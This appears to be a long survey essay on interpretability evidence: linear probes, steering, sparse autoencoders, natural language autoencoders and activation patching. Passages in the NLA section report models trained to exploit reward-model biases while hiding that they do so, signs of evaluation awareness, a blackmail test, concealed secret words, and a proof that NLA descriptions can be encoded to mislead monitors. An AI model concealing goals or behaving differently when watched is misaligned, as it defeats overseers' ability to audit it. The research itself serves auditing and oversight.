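Sometimes a probe's whole result comes from something that merely correlates with what it was meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but differences in task format explained all of that accuracy. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines probes that seem to find a model's final answer while the model is still writing out its reasoning. Such a probe may only be detecting the answer that the model is about to mention next. The paper recommends training another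 probe to predict the next mention at the same position, and checking that the original result survives the comparison.

### Taking information away and adding more

Brackets make a good test case because we know exactly what a model has to keep track of. In the string ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on such strings. Probes could recover the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets still open. But in the harder versions of the task, when the researchers removed the depth directions from the residual stream, the model closed distant brackets just as accurately as before.

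Blocking the second-layer attention head from attending to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random position instead.

The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the depth directions, but the model may still use them. Sharma and colleagues also found that the depth and distance directions help to determine where the attention head attends. The model may have enough other cues to work without the depth information, much as the window in section 2 would have broken without the first stone.

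Other studies add to the information instead of removing it. People tend to take bigger risks while a loss is only on paper and smaller ones once they have settled it, which economists call the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Using 756 matched pairs of prompts, they subtracted the average activation for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. The resulting direction also separated settled from open outcomes in new prompts. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose wagers between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. Pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, but pushing towards "open" also raised it, by 12 francs, and the median change was always zero.

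I don't think this shows that the model ignores the difference. Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly whether each outcome was settled, and steering with a similar direction raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14 to 20 per cent. If the steering hardly changed how the model classified the outcome, we shouldn't expect it to change the wagers.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight stages of training. After 1,000 steps, probes could recover the target property almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The largest model's own answer scores began at 0.52, close to guessing, and reached 0.91 only at the end of training. The information was available long before the output reflected it. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model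 and stage, and it made the answers worse in four of the other five. At Xun's threshold, we would expect about two of the 48 to show an effect by chance.

Part of the problem may be that the best direction for reading a property is often the wrong one for changing it. Suppose an activation has just two numbers and carries two properties, $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$a = x_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + x_2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}x_1 + x_2\\x_2\end{pmatrix}$$

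To read $x_1$, a probe must subtract the second number from the first, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. But adding $(1, -1)$ to the activation raises $x_1$ by 2 and lowers $x_2$, the second number, by 1. To raise $x_1$ alone, we would have to add $(1, 0)$. The two directions are the same only if the model stores the properties at right angles to each other. Xun steered along the probe's reading direction, so the results are good evidence against steering with a probe's direction and weaker evidence that the models don't use the property.

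In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), a probe could decode vertical position from a model that handles both images and text with 94 per cent accuracy, but the model itself was right about vertical position only 58.5 per cent of the time. Strengthening an internal direction for vertical position raised the model's accuracy to 79 per cent, but the best direction for decoding was not the best one for intervening.

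### Which parts of a probe matter?

A probe's direction may combine things the model uses with things it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B when the model had been instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in each would alter the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

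Ablating features near the top of both lists flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and random features 1 per cent. When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12 against 8.5 per cent. The difference also partly results from how they chose the groups, because they left the features that most affected the answer out of the probe-only group. The small overlap between the lists is more informative, but the probe ranking ignored how active each feature was. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, ablating the probe's top 16 features flipped 17.6 per cent of answers instead of 6.1. So a fair amount of the apparent gap between probe and model came from a crude way of deciding which features the probe relies on.

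### When a probe's direction does control behaviour

Nanda and colleagues used their Othello probe to change a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activations by adding a direction to them. They left the list of moves in the prompt unchanged. The model then predicted moves consistent with the altered board.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which researchers trained a probe on an LSTM, an older kind of language model, to tell whether a subject was singular or plural, then used the probe to change the model's choice of verb. An argument can be valid even though its conclusion is implausible, as in "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly". One small model in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) correctly judged nearly all valid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only 26 per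 cent of those with implausible ones. The researchers could steer these judgements using directions for validity and plausibility, and a correction built from those directions improved the model's accuracy. Smitha Muthya Sudheendra and Jaideep Srivastava also ran causal tests on representations of validity in *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026). Klein cites their paper among those showing that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what a model uses.

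Successful steering doesn't prove that researchers have found the model's own representation. *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested four steering methods on 950 concepts. The directions with the strongest effects on behaviour were almost at right angles to the sparse autoencoder features for the same concepts. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), researchers added a direction that made models perform a task, such as giving the first letter of a word. They then applied the model's last multiplication to its earlier layers to get a predicted word from each one. The right answer often didn't appear, even though the steering worked. The direction seems to encode an instruction that later layers carry out, rather than the answer.

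### A correlate or a representation?

Almost everything inside a model is correlated with thousands of things, so carrying information about something can't be enough to represent it. Yetman illustrates this with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that to navigate.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Yetman keeps the first condition and makes the second more specific. The model must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable behaviour that still works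 when circumstances change slightly, and the pattern must play a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

Yetman uses these conditions to argue against the view that language models only look up memorised answers. When Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT on data with a quarter of the possible games missing, 99.98 per cent of its moves on ordinary games were still legal. A table of memorised positions could not have supplied moves for positions it didn't contain. But flexible behaviour doesn't prove that the model has a representation, because a driver can reach an unfamiliar school just by taking every second right turn. The argument therefore depends heavily on the intervention on the board.

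Philosophers disagree about whether a representation must be able to be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a small network that checks whether things are the same. If one part signals "same" for two things that differ, and the network then gives the wrong output, it is natural to say that this part misrepresented them. Yetman drops the requirement that a representation be able to be wrong, arguing that even a correct map can lead someone astray if they hold it the wrong way round, so neither accuracy nor error in a representation explains anything by itself.

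That is true, but the condition is still useful here, since we often want to know whether a model went wrong because it had the wrong information or because it misused the right information. The possibility of error also provides a good test of whether the model uses the information. When Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations to flip a piece, the activations no longer matched the real game, and the model's moves followed the activations. If the board information were only a by-product of the move list, changing it would not have changed the moves.

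### Features of the activations or features of the model?

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that sparse autoencoders can also pick up structure that the model doesn't use. If researchers split up one layer's activations without looking at what later layers do with them, they may find patterns that describe the activations well but play no part in the model's computation.

One of its examples is a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. If later layers read colour and shape separately, the natural features are "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active at a time. But a sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few active features as possible, so it will tend to learn "red square", "blue circle" and so on, with only one active at a time. Both descriptions fit the activations perfectly, so we have to look at the later layers to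 tell which one matches the computation.

Another example is a layer of ten neurons that computes $x^2$. Each neuron contributes a bent line, and the next layer adds these up in fixed proportions to approximate the curve. Only the direction corresponding to this sum matters. The other nine directions are by-products of the calculation, but the activations alone don't show that they are unimportant. A reader who tried a standard method for finding the main directions got one that looked a bit like $x^2$, but the method didn't help explain the network.

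Several readers replied that researchers can check features after finding them, either by changing a feature to see whether the output responds as expected or by repeating the method on scrambled data to see whether it finds just as much. The paper accepts that these checks provide some evidence, but calls for a method that finds the model's own features in the first place.

Another reader thought it hardly mattered whether the model works with "red square" or with "red" and "square" separately, since people can understand both, and the effects of "red" follow from those of "red square" and "red circle". The reply was that the same defence would work for raw neurons. These describe the activations without any error, and in principle we could work out everything else from how later layers use them, but working that out is the purpose of the research.

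I find this answer convincing as far as explanation goes. If a later layer responds only to colour, a list that contains "red square" and "red circle" as unrelated items doesn't show why swapping one for the other makes no difference. But its authors say the argument is not conclusive. A first split of the activations may still be useful if researchers then revise it based on what later layers do. Newer tools that learn from several layers at once move in this direction, although the same authors think the basic versions have similar faults.

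### What decoding is good for

Decoding can rule out some explanations of a model's errors. A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the right one, or it may contain the right one and still output another. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found cases in which the right answer was decodable from the middle of the model even though the model output something else, so a lack of knowledge would not explain those errors. Strengthening the internal support for the right answer corrected most of the failures in most of the models.

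A probe can also be useful when its direction has no effect on behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied the mistakes of a medical model and found that the probe's confidence in a case was unrelated to how much steering changed the answer, with a correlation of −0.002. The probe's signal still helped to decide when the model should decline to answer. A probe used this way does have to keep working on new cases, and Klein's restaurant reviews show how easily a probe can fail to.

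## Does describing an internal state in words explain what it does?

A direction inside a model is only a list of numbers until someone describes it. At first, researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated this for neurons in GPT-2, and others later did the same for sparse autoencoder features, as Šekrst and Geld recount.

Researchers score a label by using it to predict where the unit will be active in a text, then comparing the predictions with the unit's real activity. If "legal language" is a good label, someone who knows only the label should be able to guess which words in a contract and a recipe activate the unit.

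A wrong label can still score well if it names something that happens to appear alongside what the unit responds to, like the rivers in the questions about France in section 2. The OpenAI researchers pointed out this weakness themselves.

Even a perfect score for a description shows only which inputs activate the unit. Like a probe's accuracy, it doesn't show whether later layers use the unit or what they use it for.

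### From an activation to English and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes a whole activation in a few lines of English. Anthropic researchers introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study.

The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token and writes four or five short snippets about that activation. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the snippets. It keeps the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and a final learned step turns its output into an estimate of the original activation. If the estimate is close, the snippets must have carried a lot of information about the activation.

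An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from the middle of a network in place of a word, so training begins with a "warm start". The researchers cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to turn the activation at that point into Claude's description, and the reconstructor to turn the description back into the activation. Claude received only the text, not the activation, so these first descriptions are guesses.

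The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and training makes the descriptions that led to close estimates more likely. At the same time, training improves the reconstructor's estimates. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

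If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the reconstructed one, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

The researchers compare this with the error they would get by always guessing the average activation, $\bar{h}$. The result is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

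If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The warm start alone typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. "Explained" is a statistical term here, meaning that the reconstructions resemble the activations, whether or not the text used to produce them is accurate.

### Rabbits, rewards and safety tests

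Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents possible rhymes before it starts the line that will end in one. To look for the same thing in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model continued with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits repeatedly.

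The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and used the difference to steer the model at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time and produced some odd lines, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". A harder test is to replace the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

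Steering towards "mouse" might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description of one token in the formula and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered in a random direction, although the edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

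Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, since a model with that suspicion might behave better than it would in real use. For each conversation, a grader checked the NLA's descriptions of 50 random tokens from the model's responses for these signs. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports signs in 16 per cent of cases in a test of whether Claude destroys things while coding, even though Claude never voiced a suspicion there. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

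Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect the belief. Steering the model with a direction taken from prompts about being tested raised the NLA measure, and steering the opposite way lowered it. They also made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, which lowered the measure or left it the same, though several of the differences were within noise. One result that didn't fit came from a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, where the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

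In another test, the researchers knew the right answer because they had built it into the model. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed biases supposedly common to these programs, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one. Even the higher rate is too low to make the auditor much of a safeguard, but other interpretability tools did worse on the same task.

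NLA descriptions are often wrong about the text that the model is reading. One of the rabbit descriptions quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these errors confabulations. When they used another model to check claims about the text for Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about names and 24 per cent of claims about details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the subject. For example, given a text on Korean history, the NLA named a historical source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

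For this reason, the researchers look for themes in the descriptions, especially ones that recur over several tokens, and check them with other methods. One theme they checked this way led them to faulty training data that had made a model answer English prompts in other languages.

### Pointing to a state and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine an NLA writing that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second describes what it does. The reconstructor only has to find the right activation, and the first part may be enough for that. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

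The Dallas example illustrates the same point. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first gives a reader any idea of how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Swapping Texas for California can show that such an account is wrong, but a reconstruction score can't, because it doesn't depend on any prediction about what the model will do.

In the rabbit and reward experiments, changing the words of a description changed what the model did, so they look like counterexamples. Šekrst and Geld answer that the evidence for this effect came from the steering rather than the score. A false description that produced the same reconstruction would have scored just as well. They add that the reward experiment leaves open whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

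They are right about the score, but the reward experiment is still good evidence about causes. If someone asks why the model gave an even number rather than an odd one, it helps to know that changing what the activation encodes about the reward changes the choice, whether or not we call that encoding a belief.

A more serious problem is that both experiments may mainly test the reconstructor, which turns any two pieces of English into a direction whether or not the original description was true. The difference between a text about mice and a text about rabbits might push a model towards mice even if it had not planned a rhyme. Running the same edit on a poem where the model had not planned to use "rabbit" would help to test this. Until someone does that, the experiments show that the reconstructor can produce useful steering directions, but they support the verbalizer's account less directly.

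Šekrst and Geld also doubt that the tests of evaluation awareness identify a belief. A state that responds to artificial prompts or to a benchmark's format would have produced much the same results. This seems especially likely for SWE-bench, where "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as a sign of awareness. A model can recognise the format of a famous benchmark without concluding that it is being watched. The steering test is less open to this objection, because the direction came from prompts that differed in whether they told the model it was being tested. But the researchers had added that idea themselves, so the test shows that an NLA can detect the idea without showing that it was present in ordinary conversations.

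Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made many of the same points themselves. They note that the training objective doesn't require a description to be related in meaning to the activation, and that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't encode. They checked each of their case studies with another method. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that such checks are hardest where people most want to use NLAs. For example, when people look for a hidden goal in a model that is about to be released, nobody knows the right answer.

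They propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately and routinely testing claims with the editing method. A researcher would edit one claim about what a state does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim implies. The rabbit problem applies here too, so the test would need the same control.

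### What does a good reconstruction guarantee?

True claims help reconstruction somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim on the right subject also hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. The effect was noisy, and all of these claims were about the text, not about what the activation does.

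*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced specific claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them, using a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, since the method also missed most cases of a topic that Dingeto knew the activation encoded. But the reconstructions stayed accurate when the descriptions were paraphrased and became much worse when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that they depend on the gist of a description and very little on its details.

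Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalized" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it starts. A person who reads the descriptions will be misled, but the reconstructions will be exactly the same. More generally, if $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor and $\sigma$ any reversible way of rewriting texts, then

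$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

The rewriting cancels out, so a description in code can score as well as one in plain English. The warm start and the style penalty make plain English more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so their NLAs probably don't rely on a code. The proof doesn't settle whether, among the NLAs that people actually train, those with better scores tend to give more truthful descriptions.

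In an experiment that Denamganaï describes, starting an NLA's training from false descriptions barely lowered its FVE but made its claims much less plausible. Researchers trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another from warm-start descriptions that they had asked Claude to make false. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. A Claude model judged 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible, meaning roughly that they were true of the text, down from 21 per cent before reinforcement learning. For the second NLA, the figure was only 0.7 per cent.

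Claude's false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have been much of the information the reconstructor needed. The researchers also added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every warm-start description, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. A sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation, so it only takes up space. But a false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, and training then creates no pressure to remove it.

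These NLAs were for a small model and made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. Better reconstruction also doesn't reliably make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. Late in training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about which technique the model might have used on a maths problem and when a book's author was writing.

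### Does a description reveal more than the text?

We can read a model's input without any special tools, so a description of its activations is most valuable if it contains information that the input doesn't. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions from two older methods do. "Privileged" information is information we can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. Of the two methods, Patchscopes inserts an activation into another model's prompt without any special training, and LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

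They first repeated tests from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model that saw only the text answered 64 per cent of them correctly on average. LIT, which used the activations, also scored 64 per cent, and Patchscopes scored 38 per cent. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a method has found anything beyond the text.

Li and colleagues then taught a model, but not the verbalizer, facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods. When both the people and their attributes were made up, neither method got any answers right. In another version, the names and attributes were realistic, but the researchers had shuffled which went with which. The verbalizer's answers then matched the original, stereotypical pairings better than the ones the model had learned. The researchers also taught the facts only to the verbalizer.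 It gave correct answers 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the question and method, even though the other model had never learned the facts.

So a verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge while appearing to read another model's activations. Some of those correct answers may also have been guesses, since the questions had few possible answers. The failures are hard to interpret too, because a probe that Li and colleagues trained on a larger set of invented people did no better than LIT overall. The activations may not have carried much of this knowledge in a form that any tool could easily read.

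Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but the same concern applies to the auditing experiment. In that experiment, the NLA sometimes named the invented Oxford study, which was in neither the prompts nor the text used to train the NLA. But its verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had learned about the study, so it might have decoded only a hint from the activation and filled in the rest from what it had already learned. This may not matter to an auditor, because the motive was real and the NLA helped to find it. To explain one particular recipe, though, we would need to know that the motive was active when the model added the chocolate.

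Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide better evidence that NLA descriptions can contain information that isn't in the input. They used models trained to conceal a secret word, and had an NLA describe the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. If both models read the same text, subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what comes from the text and leaves what the extra training changed.

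Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs can also bring out information that a model fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With almost every wording of the question, it did better reading descriptions of a few of its own activations than reading the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen with the text alone, so the information was already available to a more capable reader. The descriptions are therefore more useful for learning about Qwen than for learning about the writers.

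### Did the hint cause the answer?

Denamganaï tested how well descriptions separate true accounts from false ones, using published NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model. Each test contained one true account of a conversation and up to eight rivals that changed one or two of its claims. A language model had to pick the true account after reading only the NLA's description. Because some rivals look suspicious by themselves, Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from the wrong conversation, and measured how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the right description covered:

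$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with wrong description}}{1 - \text{score with wrong description}}$$

For Qwen the two scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12 per cent. For Gemma the gain was about 25 per cent. A language model that read the conversation itself gained more than 90 per cent. The descriptions were still quite good at showing which of several different conversations an activation came from. This fits Šekrst and Geld's view that reconstruction mainly rewards identification, although the descriptions were about the text, not what the activations do.

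Another of Denamganaï's experiments was about what caused a model's answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. Sometimes a model chose the hinted answer only because of the hint, and sometimes it would have chosen that answer anyway. The conversations look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires running the question without the hint.

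A linear probe could tell the two cases apart fairly well from the activation just before the answer, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint; they described the question and its topic. The probe may have relied on something related, such as how unsure the model was, and the NLAs might have mentioned the hint at another token. Still, someone reading these descriptions to learn why the model answered D would have missed the cause.

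Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. They marked the correct answers to 30 questions with a black square, then put the square next to a wrong answer on the next question. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the misleading square to see whether its answer changed. During the first 100 steps of training, the NLA's descriptions became better at showing whether the square was responsible, but they didn't improve after that. Giving the NLA activations from more layers and positions didn't help. A final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text made those claims considerably more accurate, but it didn't make the descriptions better at showing whether the square was responsible.

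Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise, and cite a study in which NLAs did not help predict the effects of changing a prompt. This lack of information may be part of the reason, but in Denamganaï's experiment the probe detected a difference that the descriptions left out, so at least part of the problem seems to be what NLAs learn to write down.

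## What does locating a responsible component establish?

To find out which part of a model is responsible for an answer, researchers change one part and run the model again. If the two runs differ only in that change, any difference in the output must come from it. This is causal evidence, which a probe or a verbal description can't provide by itself. It shows that the part matters, but it is easy to conclude more than that.

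### Swapping one activation

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a typical patching experiment. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing that component's activation with the saved one and letting the later layers compute as usual. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

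A common measure is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The numbers in this example are invented:

| Run | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower prompt, unchanged | 4 |
| Colosseum prompt, unchanged | −4 |
| Colosseum prompt, with head A patched in from the Eiffel Tower run | 2 |
| Eiffel Tower prompt, with head A ablated | 3 |

The patch covers this share of the distance between the two unchanged runs:

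$$\frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.75$$

It also switches the answer to "Paris". But ablating head A on the Eiffel Tower prompt causes a drop of only one point, and the model still answers "Paris". So head A can redirect the answer, but the model can answer correctly without it. A researcher who counted only changed answers would report that the ablation had no effect.

Patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Some part of the model must make it answer with a city rather than a date, but the answer to both prompts is a city. That part's activation is probably similar in both runs, so swapping it would have little effect on the output.

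A variant called causal tracing doesn't need a second prompt. Researchers add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which ruins the answer, and then restore the original activations in one place at a time. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of", and 0.001 once they add the noise. The tracing effect of a place in the model is how much restoring it raises that probability:

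$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, place restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, so the method gives only a rough location. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing how researchers corrupt the prompt or measure the effect can change which components seem important.

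### Three kinds of evidence about refusal

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which rises from association to intervention to counterfactuals. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

Suppose the activations $h$ at some layer predict whether the model will refuse:

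$$P(\text{refuse} \mid h) \neq P(\text{refuse})$$

This association shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might respond to violent words and separately affect both this layer and the refusal.

For the second rung, researchers set the activations to a chosen value $\tilde{h}$ and measure how often the model refuses. Pearl writes this as $P(\text{refuse} \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where "do" means that someone set the value rather than observed it. If the refusal rate changes, intervening at this layer affects refusal on the prompts they tested. This doesn't establish that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals).

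A counterfactual is about a single case. For example, if a model complied with a particular jailbreak, we can ask whether it would have refused had a certain activation been different. The answer holds for that run but may not hold for any other prompt.

Counterfactuals are hard to test in medicine because nobody can both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from the same patient at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues consider them largely unverifiable for language models too, at least without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for questions about a single run, since researchers can repeat the same prompt with one activation changed. As Joshi and colleagues insist, researchers also have to specify what else stays fixed, because different choices answer different questions and can correctly give different results. For example, the model might still comply if later components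 can react to the change, but refuse if those components are held at their original values.

The paper's main complaint about patching is that researchers often describe a component that can change a behaviour as the mechanism behind it. For example, patching the invented head A changed the answer even though the model could do without that head. Testing in both directions, as in the table, helps avoid this mistake. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. In many of these, the stronger reading depends on a verb such as "encodes", which some authors may mean quite loosely. The paper attributes the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

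### When the rest of the network reacts

The effect of an ablation depends on the remaining components as well as the one removed. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied from input to input. Because of this effect, called self-repair, a head with a small ablation effect may still contribute a lot to the model's output in the normal run.

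They compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region sing badly for a while and then recover. The first result alone would suggest that finches can't sing without the region. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that normally receive signals from the region.

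The same thing could happen in a model. If a head's output is never close to zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives later layers an unfamiliar input, and they may fail for that reason. The comparison with self-repair is looser, since the finches recovered over time while a model's later layers compensate within a single run, without learning. But both cases show that an ablation can make a part seem more or less important than it is. Replacing the activation with one from another ordinary prompt reduces the disturbance. Freezing the later components, as in section 2, prevents self-repair.

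### Waking a dormant pathway

A whole activation usually carries many kinds of information, so researchers also patch single directions within it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs

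$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The output ignores the first value. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so the third does all the work. Now take a run with input 1, where the hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch in the run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally. This gives

$$(1,0,1) + \frac{5-1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3,2,1)$$

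and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. That is exactly what patching the third value would have given, but the third value hasn't changed. The difference between the inputs came from the first value, which the output ignores, and reached the output through the second, which is normally dormant.

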